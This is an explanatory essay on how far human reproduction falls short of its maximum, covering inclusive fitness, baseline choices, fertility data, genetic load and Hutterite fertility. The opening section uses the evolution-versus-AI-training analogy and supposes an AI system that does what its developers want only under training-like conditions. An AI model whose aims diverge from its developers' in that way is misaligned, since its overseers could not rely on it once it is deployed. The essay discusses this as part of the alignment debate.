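# Measuring how far human reproduction falls short of the maximum attainable

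## What does it mean to say that people have fewer children than they could?

Humans evolved by natural selection, which makes inherited traits more common when they help their bearers reproduce. Yet most people have far fewer children than their health and income would allow. In 2023 Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, questioned an accusation often based on this fact, that if humans cared at all about spreading their genes, they would use today's wealth to raise "fifty-child families" instead of spending it on pampered dogs and smart sitting rooms. She argued that humans do surprisingly well if the test is lasting existence.

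AI researchers are interested in this shortfall because of an analogy between evolution and AI training. Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that improve its score. Natural selection worked on human ancestors in a roughly similar way, keeping the gene variants whose carriers left more offspring. Neither process writes its goal directly into the resulting mind. Humans evolved hunger, lust, fear and love, which led to children often enough in prehistoric conditions. Contraception later let people satisfy many of the same urges without having children. An AI system might likewise do what its developers want only while conditions resemble those of its training. In this debate, a mind is misaligned when its aims differ from what the selecting or training process selected for. Writers on AI risk such as Nate Soares and Jacob Cannell disagree about what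 the human case proves. A figure for how far people fall short seems like the obvious evidence, but calculating one requires first deciding what to count and what to compare it with.

### Fitness and inclusive fitness

Selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of those differences, and that some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring they leave. Suppose that one organism in a hundred carries a gene variant whose carriers leave 2.1 surviving offspring on average, while the rest leave 2. In the simplest case, where each organism reproduces alone and passes on its genes intact, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 5 per cent every generation, rising from 1 to 99 to 1 to 1 in about 94 generations. Averages of 10.5 and 10 would give the same result, because only the ratio between them matters. Saying that selection "wants" people to have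 children is shorthand for this arithmetic, which doesn't require any organism to want offspring or know what they are.

In biology, fitness is the expected contribution of an individual or a genotype (a particular genetic make-up) to later generations. It is defined as an expected value because luck affects how many children a person actually has. Lightning may kill one identical twin at fifteen while the other lives to raise five children, but if they lived in the same surroundings, they had the same fitness because they had the same genes. The number of children one person has is therefore only evidence of that person's fitness, and rather poor evidence, but over thousands of people the luck mostly averages out.

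People can also get their genes into later generations by helping relatives reproduce. In *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, the biologist W. D. Hamilton (1964) built a mathematical model of relatives who affect one another's reproduction. He found a quantity, which he named inclusive fitness, that plays the same role in this model as ordinary fitness does when relatives have no such effects. An individual's inclusive fitness is its own reproduction, minus whatever part was due to help from others, plus the effects of its actions on the reproduction of relatives, each weighted by relatedness.

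Relatedness is roughly the chance that a relative carries a copy of the same gene by common descent. It is one half for a child, since each parent passes on half of his or her genes. It is also one half for a full sister, who passes on half of her own genes, so it is one quarter for a nephew or niece. For a first cousin it is one eighth. The science writer Razib Khan, in *The genetical evolution of social behaviour*, retells the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's joke that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins. Two times one half is 1, and so is eight times one eighth, so either rescue would on average save as many copies of a gene as Haldane's death would destroy. A gene for helping relatives can spread when *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between helper and relative, *b* is the number of offspring the relative gains, and *c* is the number the helper gives up.

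Inclusive fitness is easy to miscount. Suppose a woman has three children, one of whom she could raise only because her own mother looked after it. She has also helped her sister, who has six children and would have had four without that help. The woman's own reproduction counts as two children, because the third depended on the grandmother. Her sister's two extra children count for half each, because a niece or nephew carries half as many of the woman's genes as her own child does. Her inclusive fitness is therefore 2 + 2 × ½ = 3, in units of her own children. The other four nieces and nephews add nothing, since they would have existed anyway. If such children counted for every aunt, uncle and grandparent, the same child would be counted for a dozen people.

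Childlessness is therefore not an evolutionary failure in itself. The Conversation's *Origins of altruism* gives the standard example of sterile workers in social insects, such as ants. A gene that makes some of its carriers sterile can still spread if those carriers give enough help to relatives with the same gene.

Hamilton claimed that, where his model applies, organisms will usually come to act as if they were trying to maximize their inclusive fitness, not that they actually have this aim. An organism could act this way even if its only motives were hunger, lust and affection for babies.

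### Baseline and shortfall

Whether somebody "could" have had more children depends on what one allows to change. The same woman might have managed one more child on her present income, several more if she had started at eighteen, and more again if she had paid other women to carry them. Each of these is a different baseline, meaning the level of reproduction against which one compares actual reproduction. The shortfall is then

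shortfall = 1 − *W* / *W*<sub>ref</sub>

where *W* is actual reproduction and *W*<sub>ref</sub> is the baseline. Both have to be in the same units, so that one does not compare births with, say, children who reached adulthood. A woman with two children has a shortfall of 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, or 75 per cent, against a baseline of eight. One can also give the factor by which the baseline exceeds the actual figure, which is *W*<sub>ref</sub> / *W*, here 4. Against Grace's fifty, the same woman has a shortfall of 96 per cent and the factor is 25.

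Both the percentage shortfall and the factor are useful. Percentages bunch together as the baseline rises. A tenfold gap is a shortfall of 90 per cent, a hundredfold gap 99 per cent and a thousandfold gap 99.9 per cent, so the factor is easier to read for very high baselines. But the factor can't be calculated for people without children, because that requires dividing by zero, whereas their shortfall is 1. Averaging factors can also mislead. If one woman has one child and another has three, their shortfalls against a baseline of eight are 7/8 and 5/8. The mean is 3/4, which is also the shortfall of a woman with two children. Their factors are 8 and about 2.7, with a mean of about 5.3, although a woman with two children has a factor of 4. A population's factor should therefore be calculated from its average number of children.

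A shortfall doesn't show why people had fewer children than they could. A couple who long for children but cannot have any have a shortfall of 1 against every baseline, and so does a couple who never wanted any. Because misalignment concerns people's aims, showing it would require a further argument about why people fell short, even if the shortfall were enormous.

### How many children people have now

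Almost nobody has records of who helped whose children survive, so in practice estimates of *W* for a large population start from births. The usual measure is the total fertility rate, the number of births a woman would have if she lived through her fertile years and gave birth at a given set of age-specific rates. For whole continents, Our World in Data's *Fertility rate* (2024) adds up the births per woman in each five-year age group from 15–19 to 45–49 and multiplies the sum by five, because a woman spends five years in each group.

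South Korea's 2025 figures show how the sum works. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) gives 21.2 births per 1,000 women aged 25–29, 73.1 at ages 30–34 and 52.1 at 35–39. These rates add up to 146.4. Each age group spans five years, so multiplying by five gives 732 births per 1,000 women, or 0.73 per woman. Women under 25 and over 39 account for the rest of the national rate of 0.8.

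This sum need not describe any actual woman's life. Pew Research Center's *5 facts about global fertility trends* explains that it assumes birth rates at each age stay the same throughout women's fertile years and that no woman dies during them. The rate also counts babies who die young, and it can mislead when people change the timing of births. In South Korea, the rate at ages 25–29 fell from 30.6 per 1,000 women in 2020 to 21.2 in 2025, while the rate at ages 35–39 rose from 42.3 to 52.1. If some of the younger women are only postponing births, they will have more children than the 2025 rate implies. The calculation leaves out men, but where the sexes are about equally numerous, men must have about as many children on average as women, since every child has one father and one mother.

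The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world's fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. These are still the UN's newest estimates, and Our World in Data expects the next update in July 2027. The World Bank series in FRED's *Fertility Rate, Total for the World* (2026) gives a slightly lower rate of 2.19 for 2024, less than half its 1963 peak of 5.31.

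The UN's projections for 2026 range from 5.84 births per woman in Chad and 5.81 in Somalia down to 0.75 in Hong Kong and 0.70 in Macau. Some of the low figures are already out of date. The UN projected 0.86 for Taiwan in 2026, but Taiwan's official rate had already fallen from 0.885 in 2024 to 0.695 in 2025 (Taipei Times, 2026). South Korea's rate, by contrast, rose by 0.05 to its present 0.8. Across countries, the range is about 0.7 to 5.8 births per woman, or a little over eightfold.

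Most people live in places towards the lower end of this range. Pew Research Center gives UN projections for 2025 of 4.0 births per woman in Africa, 1.9 in Asia, 1.8 in Latin America and the Caribbean, 1.6 in Northern America and 1.4 in Europe. A rate of about 2.1 keeps a population constant in the long run, leaving migration aside. N-IUSSP's *Total fertility by gross national income (GNI) per capita*, which draws on UN data, reports that 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68 per cent of the world's population, were below that level by 2024.

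Demographers and economists disagree about whether the world as a whole has fallen below replacement fertility. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think humanity is probably below replacement as of 2026, according to the abstract of their paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Fernández-Villaverde, who has analysed trends in more than 180 countries, believes the UN's estimates are probably too high in many places, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Demographic Winter Is Coming*. He may well be right, and the UN's projection for Taiwan was clearly too high. But this disagreement hardly affects the size of the shortfall. Against a baseline of eight births, a world rate of 2.25 gives a shortfall of 72 per cent and a rate of 2.1 gives 74 per cent. The choice of country (27 per cent for Chad, 91 per cent for Taiwan) and the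 choice of baseline both matter much more.

### Candidates for the baseline

An obvious candidate for the number of children people could have is natural fertility, the births that women have where couples do not change their behaviour according to how many children they already have. The total fecundity rate is higher. It is a modelled maximum for women who are continuously sexually active, use no contraception, have no abortions and whose next pregnancy is not delayed by breastfeeding.

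People who think the conditions of human evolution are the right test will prefer to use the number of children that foragers raised to adulthood as the standard. The most prolific men and women on record provide a much higher standard, though some of those men had powers that hardly anyone else has had. The standard could also be the number of children that leaves the most descendants several generations later, which need not be the largest number a person can have. Biologists can also compare humans with other species, allowing for differences such as body size.

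The remaining candidates depend on technology. A man can now father many children through sperm donation without raising any of them. Surrogacy lets a woman have children without carrying each pregnancy herself, and laboratory-made eggs would let her have more children than the limited supply in her ovaries allows. A clone would carry nearly all of a person's genes, whereas a child carries half.

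## Should we count births, surviving children, descendants or gene copies?

Births are better recorded than any other unit, but they are a poor guide to fitness where many children die. A woman who has six children and loses three in infancy adds as many adults to the next generation as a woman who has three and loses none, but her count of births is twice as high. The error is usually small when comparing neighbours, who face similar risks, but it can be large when comparing a modern country with a historical population in which many children died. Counting only the children who reach adulthood removes this error, and Hamilton defined inclusive fitness in terms of adult offspring.

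### Grandchildren and later descendants

Adult children may have no children themselves, so one could also count grandchildren or later descendants. The longest-term measure is long-run genetic contribution, the expected share of a later population's genes that comes from a given person. Each parent passes on half of their genes to a child, so a descendant *q* generations later carries on average (½)<sup>*q*</sup> of the person's genes for each line of descent that connects the two. The share is the sum of these fractions over everyone alive at the later date, divided by the number of people.

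Young, Chesterton and colleagues (2023), in *The long-lasting legacy of reproduction*, calculated this share for people born between 1575 and 1735 in two Swiss parishes, using family records that run to 1990, about ten generations later. They also checked how well simpler counts predicted it. Births explained 28 per cent of the variation between people, children surviving to adulthood 32 per cent, and grandchildren 57 per cent. They had expected surviving children to predict it clearly better than births, but the difference was small enough to be chance. One possible reason is that parents who lost a baby often had another soon afterwards, so the number who grew up changed little.

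Even after people have grandchildren, their long-term contribution to the population depends a lot on luck. In the Swiss records, 73 per cent of people had contributed nothing to the local population of 1990. About a fifth of the whole sample had at least one grandchild but were still in this group. Some of their descendants had moved away, so contributing nothing locally doesn't necessarily mean that the family died out.

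The average individual's shortfall against the most successful one also depends on which generation is counted. Mosna, Courtiol and colleagues (2026), in *The legacy of privilege*, studied spotted hyenas in Tanzania, whose daughters inherit their mother's social rank and keep its advantages. The most prolific female had 19 offspring and the mean was 3.8, a shortfall of 80 per cent. For grandoffspring, the highest figure was 106 and the mean was 8.2, a shortfall of 92 per cent. The number of grandoffspring also predicted long-run genetic contribution better than the number of offspring did, as in the Swiss parishes.

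Counting descendants without weighting them by relatedness is useful for only a generation or two. Murphy (2004), in *Tracing Very Long-Term Kinship Networks Using SOCSIM*, simulated several centuries of births, marriages and deaths in a population that began with 4,000 people and had roughly British rates. About three-quarters of those born in 1300–15 had no descendants among the people born in 1800–15, mostly because they had died before they could reproduce. In the version with almost no population growth, the others had an average of 1,768 descendants each among the 1,814 people born in the later period. Someone who raised ten children would therefore have hardly any more descendants after 500 years than someone who raised two, provided both lines survived. Their genetic contributions could still be very different, because the later population might descend from one of them through many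 more lines than from the other.

### Timing

None of these counts reflects when children are born, yet a group with smaller families can grow faster if its generations are shorter. Suppose that couples in one group raise three children each, with 20 years between generations, while couples in another raise four, with 35 years between generations. Each generation multiplies the first group by 1.5 and the second by 2. The first group grows at ln(1.5)/20, or 2.03 per cent a year, and the second at ln(2)/35, or 1.98 per cent. After 140 years, the first group has grown 17-fold over seven generations and the second 16-fold over four.

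The general formula is *r* ≈ ln(*R*<sub>0</sub>)/*μ*. Here *r* is the yearly growth rate and *μ* is the mothers' average age at childbearing. *R*<sub>0</sub> is the net reproduction rate, the number of daughters a newborn girl can expect to bear, given both fertility and mortality. Murphy points out that growth is a little faster when mothers' ages vary, because the early births gain more than the late ones lose. If *σ* is the standard deviation of those ages, a closer approximation comes from solving

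(*σ*²/2)*r*² − *μr* + ln(*R*<sub>0</sub>) = 0.

With a standard deviation of seven years, the second group's rate rises from 1.98 to 2.01 per cent, which is still less than 2.03.

Timing makes a measurable difference in real populations too. *Eco-evolutionary dynamics in a contemporary human population* reports that women's age at first birth explained 15.9 per cent of the variation in their lifetime contributions to population growth. The advantage of having children early depends on how fast the population is growing. *Defining fitness in an uncertain world* explains that the geneticist R. A. Fisher, in his formula for an individual's value to future generations, discounted later offspring at the population's growth rate. At 2 per cent growth, a child born 15 years later counts for *e*<sup>−0.3</sup>, or 0.74, of a child born now. At zero growth the two count equally, and in a shrinking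 population the later child counts for more. About two-thirds of the world's people now live in places with below-replacement fertility, so having children late may do little or nothing to reduce their genetic contribution, as long as it doesn't mean having fewer.

Growth rates don't suit the shortfall formula. A population of constant size has a growth rate of zero, so its shortfall would be 100 per cent against any growing baseline, whether that baseline grew by 0.1 or 2 per cent a year. High growth rates also can't last, because a population that grew by 2 per cent a year would be several hundred million times as large after a thousand years.

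### Counting relatives' children once

Counting births also leaves out help to relatives. Inclusive fitness adds only the relatives' children who would not have existed without that help, and adding all the relatives' children inflates the total. Suppose two sisters have two children each and have never helped each other. If each sister adds half a child for every niece or nephew, their scores total 6, although they have only 4 children between them. Their childless brother, who has never met the children, adds another 2.

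Professional biologists can make this mistake too. *Honest signaling and the double counting of inclusive fitness* (Levin, Caro and colleagues, 2019) discusses a chick that begs for less food than it could get, which leaves each parent with enough to raise one extra chick later. If the parents stay together, the two extra chicks are full siblings and count for 2 × ½ = 1. If the parents separate and find new mates, the extra chicks are half-siblings and count for 2 × ¼ = ½. Only these two chicks belong in the sum, because the parents' other later chicks would have hatched however much the first chick begged. Bebbington and Kingma had counted those others too when they argued that separation makes no difference because the chick gets two sets of half-siblings instead of one set of full siblings. The corrected sum implies that chicks should beg more where parents often separate, and data from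 60 bird species fit that prediction.

Researchers still disagree about how much of other people's help to subtract. Fromhage and Jennions have proposed replacing inclusive fitness with "folk inclusive fitness", which adds back the benefits and harms that an individual receives from others, because they worried that subtracting all help leads to absurd results in species where nobody can breed alone. Wild and West (2026) reply in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness* that one should subtract only the help that departs from the population's average. In the earlier example of the woman whose mother made her third child possible, they would subtract the child from her total only if such help were unusual.

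Wild and West's formula for inclusive fitness starts from the population's average reproduction and adds the effects of behaving differently from the average, weighting effects on relatives by relatedness. Somebody who behaves like the average therefore has an inclusive fitness equal to average reproduction. Across a whole population the differences cancel out, so the mean number of children is enough to measure the shortfall. Inclusive fitness matters for judging whether a particular childless aunt has fallen short, but it doesn't reduce the shortfall of a whole population with few children.

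The number of children raised to adulthood is the most useful measure for comparing populations. It accounts for child mortality and doesn't require family records spanning generations. Births are a fair substitute where nearly every child survives. Counting grandchildren is worth the extra work where growing up in a large family might reduce children's own chances of having a family.

### Relative and absolute fitness

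The number of children somebody can expect to raise is a measure of absolute fitness. Relative fitness is that number divided by the population's average, so it always averages 1 across the population. A whole population can therefore fall short of the maximum only in absolute fitness.

If 1,000 couples raise two children each, every couple contributes 2 of the 2,000 children, or 0.1 per cent of the next generation. If one couple raises ten while the others still raise two, it contributes 10 of 2,008, or 0.5 per cent, and its relative fitness rises from 1 to almost 5. If all the couples raise ten, each contributes 10 of 10,000, which is 0.1 per cent again.

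If a couple raises two children but could have raised ten, its shortfall is about 80 per cent in both absolute and relative fitness. If every couple is in this position, the population's shortfall is 80 per cent in absolute fitness but zero in relative fitness. Any one couple could have increased its relative fitness by having more children, but they could not all have done so at once, so a population as a whole cannot fall short in relative fitness.

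Part of a population can come to hold a smaller share of the population's genes. South Korea's 0.8 births per woman is about 36% of the world average of 2.25. If such a difference lasts, and leaving aside migration, mortality and the timing of births, South Koreans' share of humanity's genes should fall and other people's combined share should rise by the same amount.

### Does selection favour a gene's frequency or its number of copies?

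Two writers on AI risk disagreed over the same distinction in 2023. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell assumed that evolution maximizes roughly the number of copies of human genes, and concluded from a comparison with other apes that humans are an enormous success. The commenter TekhneMakre objected that selection promotes genes that increase their frequency relative to the alternatives, whether or not the total number of copies grows.

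TekhneMakre's argument used two imaginary genes. Carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than other members of their species, but every copy of A makes all members, carriers or not, reproduce slightly less. Carriers of gene B reproduce slightly less than the others, but every copy of B makes all members reproduce slightly more. TekhneMakre claimed that A will spread to the whole species, even if the species then dies out, and that B will disappear.

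Suppose that carriers of A leave 5 per cent more offspring than non-carriers, and that everyone's reproduction falls in proportion to the share of carriers, with the loss reaching 20 per cent when everyone carries A. The loss affects both groups equally, so it doesn't change the ratio between their numbers of offspring, and A spreads just as fast as the harmless variant with a 5 per cent advantage in the earlier example. Once everyone carries A, each organism leaves 1.05 × 0.8 = 0.84 offspring, and a population of a million would then die out in about 80 generations.

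Now suppose that carriers of B leave 5 per cent fewer offspring than non-carriers, that B raises everyone's reproduction by up to 20 per cent in proportion to its share of the population, and that half the population carries it at the start. The number of copies of B increases at first because the population is growing, but B's share falls. Once that share drops below about 26 per cent, the number of copies falls too. Selection within the species therefore makes B rarer, even though a species in which everybody carried B would grow by 14 per cent a generation.

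TekhneMakre added that the argument depends on the species having a fixed amount of room, and that selection comes closer to favouring gene count while a species is expanding. That seems to concede too much, because in a population that mixes freely, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers changes by the same 5 per cent whether or not there is room to grow.

Cannell's better reply was that species consist of local groups with limited movement between them, so a gene that damages its own group may become rarer when groups compete. He pointed to the defences that organisms have evolved against genetic parasites, such as stretches of DNA that copy themselves around the genome. The figures for gene B partly support him. Take two groups of 1,000, one with B in 90 per cent of its members and the other with B in 10 per cent. After one generation B's share has fallen slightly in both groups. But the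 first group has grown to 1,127 and the second only to 1,015, so B's share of the two together has risen from 50 to 51.6 per cent. If the groups start at 60 and 40 per cent instead, B's overall share falls to 48.9 per cent. Competition between groups can therefore make a gene like B more common overall, but only if the groups differ a good deal, and migration tends to make them alike.

Even when Cannell's mechanism works, it does so by raising B's frequency in the whole population, so it is not evidence that selection favours gene count. In their later dialogue, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, TekhneMakre argued that competition within our ancestral species, rather than between species, produced nearly all of the design of humans. That is plausible, because a species goes through many generations for each time it splits or dies out.

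Cannell also thought that the choice hardly mattered, because humans score well on any reasonable measure. Humanity as a whole cannot score well or badly on relative frequency within the species, though, because the average is 1 by definition. Another commenter objected that a gene could cut a population from a million to ten and still get a perfect score if it spread to all the survivors, and that if the species died out there would be no frequency to measure. Absolute numbers are the right unit for asking whether a species is flourishing or in danger, while frequency is the right unit for asking what selection favoured in human ancestors and whether a particular person is doing it.

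### Genetic load

Population genetics has a shortfall measure of its own. Genetic load, in the definition that Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, use, is

*L* = (*w*<sub>max</sub> − *w̄*) / *w*<sub>max</sub>

where *w̄* is the population's average fitness and *w*<sub>max</sub> is the fitness of the fittest genotype. This equals 1 − *w̄*/*w*<sub>max</sub>, which is the shortfall formula with the best genotype as the baseline.

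Harmful mutation is one source of load. If each person has on average *U* new harmful mutations, and their effects multiply, the population's average fitness settles at *e*<sup>−*U*</sup> times that of somebody with no harmful mutations. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* takes an estimate of 2.2 for *U*, which gives an average fitness of 0.11 and a load of 89 per cent. If selection worked entirely through the deaths of offspring, each adult would need about nine offspring to replace itself, or about 18 per woman. Women do not have 18 children on average, so the simple model must omit something. Some of the deaths may happen before anyone knows of a pregnancy. Van Oosterhout, Marcu and Immler (2022), in *Accounting for the genetic load in assisted reproductive technology*, suggest that selection against harmful mutations might contribute to the loss of up to nearly 90 per cent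 of fertilised eggs.

A more basic objection is that nobody has the ideal genotype. In the 1950s, Haldane and the geneticist H. J. Muller calculated loads by comparing real populations with a hypothetical individual who had the best version of every gene. Theodosius Dobzhansky answered in 1957 that a person with no harmful mutations might well be a superman, but that no such person had ever lived. Sewall Wright and Ernst Mayr made similar criticisms.

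Galeota-Sprung and colleagues calculated the load against both a person with no harmful mutations and the fittest person likely to exist. In one of their examples, 5 per cent of the genome is functional and a harmful mutation reduces fitness by 1 per cent in somebody who inherits it from both parents. A person with no harmful mutations would have 4.95 times the average fitness, which gives a load of 80 per cent, but the chance that a given person is free of them is about *e*<sup>−320</sup>, effectively zero. The fittest person expected among a billion has only 1.56 times the average fitness, which gives a load of 36 per cent. If 10 per cent of the genome is functional, the two loads are 96 and 47 per cent.

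Geneticists now have separate names for the two comparisons. In *Substitution load revisited*, Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2025) use "lag load" for the gap between the average and a theoretical best genotype, and "lead" for the gap between the average and the best genotype present. They divide the lead by the average, not the maximum, so the lead in the first example is 0.56 instead of 0.36.

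Wright's side has the stronger argument about which individuals selection can act on, since selection can't favour somebody who doesn't exist. An ideal can still be a legitimate baseline if one says what it is for. But using real individuals also has a drawback. *On the relationship between the load and the variance of relative fitness* describes how a few very fit individuals can raise the load enormously while leaving the population almost unchanged. In a million people with an average fitness of 1, a single person with a fitness of 100 would raise the load to 99 per cent.

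Baselines taken from the most prolific people in history have the same drawback, and it is worse because a record number of children partly reflects luck. The record also tends to rise as we search more people, even if human reproduction has not changed.

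## How many children do women have when nobody limits births?

The average for a whole population is a safer baseline than one person's record. To estimate how many children women have when nobody limits births, demographers usually turn to the Hutterites, an Anabaptist Christian group, like the Amish, who live in farming colonies and hold their property in common. Their first communes formed in the Tyrol in the sixteenth century, and they moved to North America in the late nineteenth.

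Many religious groups oppose birth control, but *Modelling the age pattern of fertility* explains that the Hutterites stood out for how strictly they avoided it, at least until the second half of the twentieth century. They also kept detailed family records, which the colonies' preachers checked for consistency. Researchers obtained these records in the 1950s and 1960s, and one team added interviews to produce complete birth histories for 562 families.

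In a 1953 study of the Hutterites as they were around 1950, Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer found that women past 45 had a median of 10.4 births. The population had 45.9 births a year per 1,000 people, according to *Declining Fertility in a Religious Isolate* (Laing 1980). It had only about 4 deaths per 1,000, so it was growing fast enough to double in 17 years.

In 1965, the demographer Ansley Coale made the Hutterites the standard for measuring other populations. His index of marital fertility divides the births married women had by the births they would have had at the Hutterite rates for their ages. Rusterholz (2017), in *Deux enfants c'est déjà pas mal*, works through the calculation for the Swiss canton of Vaud in 1980. At Hutterite rates, the canton's married women would have had about 27,100 babies that year. They had 5,671, so the index is about 0.2, and married women's shortfall from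 the Hutterite baseline, which is one minus the index, is about 0.8.

Published figures for Hutterite fertility differ because they describe women who married at different ages. Coale's rates for married women are 0.300 births a year at ages 15–19, 0.550 at 20–24, 0.502 at 25–29, 0.447 at 30–34, 0.406 at 35–39, 0.222 at 40–44 and 0.061 at 45–49. At these rates, a woman who is married from 15 to 50 would have 12.4 births, and one who marries on her twentieth birthday would have 10.9. Writers often quote the second figure as the Hutterites' total fertility rate, although the average Hutterite woman in 1950 married at 22, which would give her 9.8 births. Marrying at 21 would give 10.4, which matches Eaton and Mayer's median.

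### What counts as natural fertility

Demographers call the Hutterites a natural-fertility population. The French demographer Louis Henry defined natural fertility in 1961 as "fertility which exists or has existed in the absence of deliberate birth control". *The Fertility of Agricultural and Non-Agricultural Traditional Societies* (Bentley, Goldberg and Jasienska, 1993) explains that he later narrowed birth control to mean only behaviour that depends on the number of children already born.

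A couple who avoid sex for two years after every birth still have natural fertility, because they do the same after the first child as after the seventh. Stopping after the fourth child does not count, because the couple's behavior then depends on how many children they already have. The term is a little misleading, since long abstinence after each birth, whatever its purpose, can greatly reduce the number of children a woman has.

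It is also hard to be sure that a population has natural fertility. Henry picked out 13 populations that seemed to have it, and demographers then looked for birth control elsewhere by checking whether older women had fewer births than older women in those 13. But nobody had tested whether couples in the 13 were themselves stopping at a certain number of children. *Twins Support the Absence of Parity-Dependent Fertility Control in Pretransition Populations* uses a test that doesn't need a reference group. Twins give parents one more child than they would otherwise have had at that point, so parents who were aiming for a particular number should have fewer births afterwards. The results support the view that couples in populations whose fertility had not yet fallen weren't aiming for a particular number. The test would miss couples who limited births only when times were hard, but it would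 be odd if couples who knew how to do that never did it because they already had many children.

### How typical are the Hutterites?

Women in most populations with natural fertility have far fewer births than Hutterite women. Bentley, Goldberg and Jasienska collected figures for 57 traditional societies and found an average of 6.1 births per woman. The 12 groups that mainly foraged averaged 5.6, the 14 that practised shifting cultivation averaged 5.4, and the 31 that farmed the same land repeatedly averaged 6.6.

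The average excludes groups in which couples abstained for more than six months after a birth. It also excludes groups in which more than 10 per cent of women had never been able to conceive, because such a high figure suggests sexually transmitted disease. Including these groups would probably lower the average somewhat.

Kenneth Campbell and James Wood had earlier found the same average, 6.1, in a sample of 70 populations. The two results are not fully independent, because 32 of the 57 populations in the later survey came from the earlier one. In *Is the Fertility of Agriculturalists Higher Than That of Nonagriculturalists?* (1993), the later team, Bentley, Jasienska and Goldberg, rechecked Campbell and Wood's sources and found duplicate populations, unreliable data and groups whose way of life was changing quickly. Correcting these problems barely changed the overall average, which stayed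 between 5.9 and 6.2. The two teams did disagree about whether farmers had more births than other peoples.

Fifteen groups whose way of life was changing, most of them former foragers, averaged 6.9 births. The Inuit of Hall Beach in Canada had 11.1 around 1970, as many as the Hutterites. Milan's *A Demographic Study of an Eskimo Village on the North Slope* reports an average of 10.5 births among women past menopause in the Alaskan village of Wainwright in 1968, although there were only 17 of them. Bentley and colleagues suggest that contact with industrial society had weakened customs that had spaced births, such as abstinence and long breastfeeding.

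Other Anabaptists have also come close to the Hutterites' fertility. *High Fertility of Old Colony Mennonites in Mexico* (Felt, Ridley and colleagues, 1990) studied a community that had mostly moved from Canada in the 1920s and used no artificial birth control. The researchers matched church records with a partial census from 1967 to check 560 women's reproductive histories. Women over 45 had a median of 9.5 births. Unlike the Hutterites, the Mennonites did not share their property, so very high fertility doesn't require communal support for children.

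Some Amish still have families of this size. *Amish fertility in the United States* estimates marital fertility from a national survey, using language and way of life to identify the Amish. Farm households that spoke Pennsylvania Dutch and had no telephone had a rate of 11.2 births, compared with 4.1 for married women nationwide. The comparable Hutterite figure is 12.4, for women married from age 15, because both rates describe women who are married throughout their childbearing years.

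A study cited by Bentley and colleagues found that among the Turkana, herders in Kenya, nomadic women averaged 7.2 births and settled women 5.7, but both groups averaged about 4.4 surviving children. The nomads had lost more babies, and when a baby dies, the mother stops breastfeeding and can conceive again sooner. The deaths therefore led to some of the nomads' extra births.

### Ten births is not a biological limit

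The Hutterites' average of about ten children is clearly too low to be the human maximum. *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* describes it as the theoretical maximum for the species, on the grounds that the Hutterites were free from contraception, disease and the delay that breastfeeding causes. But Hutterite women in 1950 married at 22 on average, several years after most of them could have begun having children, and 5.4 per cent of those over 30 were unmarried. Marrying at 15 instead of 22 would have added 2.6 births at Coale's rates.

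Genetics may also have lowered Hutterite fertility slightly. Hutterites descend from a small number of founders and marry within the group, so many couples are distantly related. *Inbreeding effects on fertility in humans* (1999) reports that the most inbred Hutterite women took longer to conceive and had longer gaps between births than others, but did not lose more pregnancies.

The importance of marriage became obvious when Hutterite fertility fell. Laing compared the Hutterites of Alberta in 1971 with the whole North American Hutterite population that Eaton and Mayer had described two decades earlier. The birth rate had dropped from 45.9 to 38.4 per 1,000. Women's average age at marriage had risen from 22.0 to 24.9, and the proportion of women over 30 who were unmarried had risen from 5.4 to 14.8 per cent. At Coale's rates, marrying 2.9 years later reduces a woman's births by about 1.6,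 even if she and her husband never use contraception. Fertility within marriage had fallen too, so later marriage was not the only cause. After the fall, the population was still growing by about 3.5 per cent a year.

### The total fecundity rate

One can estimate a higher limit from how quickly one birth can follow another. After giving birth, a woman cannot conceive for a while. She then waits some months for conception and carries the pregnancy to term. As *Fertility, Proximate Determinants of* explains, a miscarriage lengthens the gap, because it adds a short pregnancy, a brief infertile period and another wait. *Proximate Determinants* (2017), a set of university course notes, gives typical figures for women who do not breastfeed. They are infertile for 1.5 months and wait 7.5 months to conceive, miscarriages add 2 months on average, and the pregnancy that succeeds takes 9. The interval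 is therefore

1.5 + 7.5 + 2 + 9 = 20 months.

The total fecundity rate, the modelled maximum number of births per woman without birth control or breastfeeding, is usually taken to be 15.3. At one birth every 20 months, 15.3 births take 306 months, or 25.5 years.

Demographers estimate the total fecundity rate by starting from actual birth rates and undoing the estimated effects of marriage, contraception, abortion and breastfeeding. Nobody measured the fertile span of 25.5 years; it is the span that gives the estimated rate when divided by 20 months. John Bongaarts, who developed this method in the 1970s, repeated it with newer surveys from 36 developing countries. *Modeling the fertility impact of the proximate determinants* (Bongaarts, 2015) gives an average of 15.4, with estimates for single countries ranging from 10.8 in Nepal to 19.2 in Zambia. Some of this spread may reflect real differences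 in sterility or in how often couples have sex. Some must come from errors in the surveys and the model, and Bongaarts could not separate the causes.

The number of births depends heavily on the wait for conception. An average wait of 7.5 months corresponds to a chance of conceiving of about 13 per cent a month, whereas *The Global Decline in Human Fertility* gives 20 to 30 per cent per menstrual cycle. If women kept a 25 per cent monthly chance throughout the same 25.5 years, the wait would fall to 4 months and the interval between births to 16.5 months, resulting in 18.5 births. Fertility declines with age, so women could hardly sustain that chance for so long, and the lower average is reasonable.

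Comparing the model with the Hutterites at each age shows that 15.3 is not a strict maximum either. The modelled rates by age in *Proximate Determinants* add up to 15.2 births. Before 35 they are higher than the rates of married Hutterites, but after 35 they add up to 3.2 births, while a married Hutterite woman could expect 3.4. A real population cannot exceed a true biological maximum, so the total fecundity rate is better understood as an average for ordinary women under unusually favourable conditions, and some women will have more births than that.

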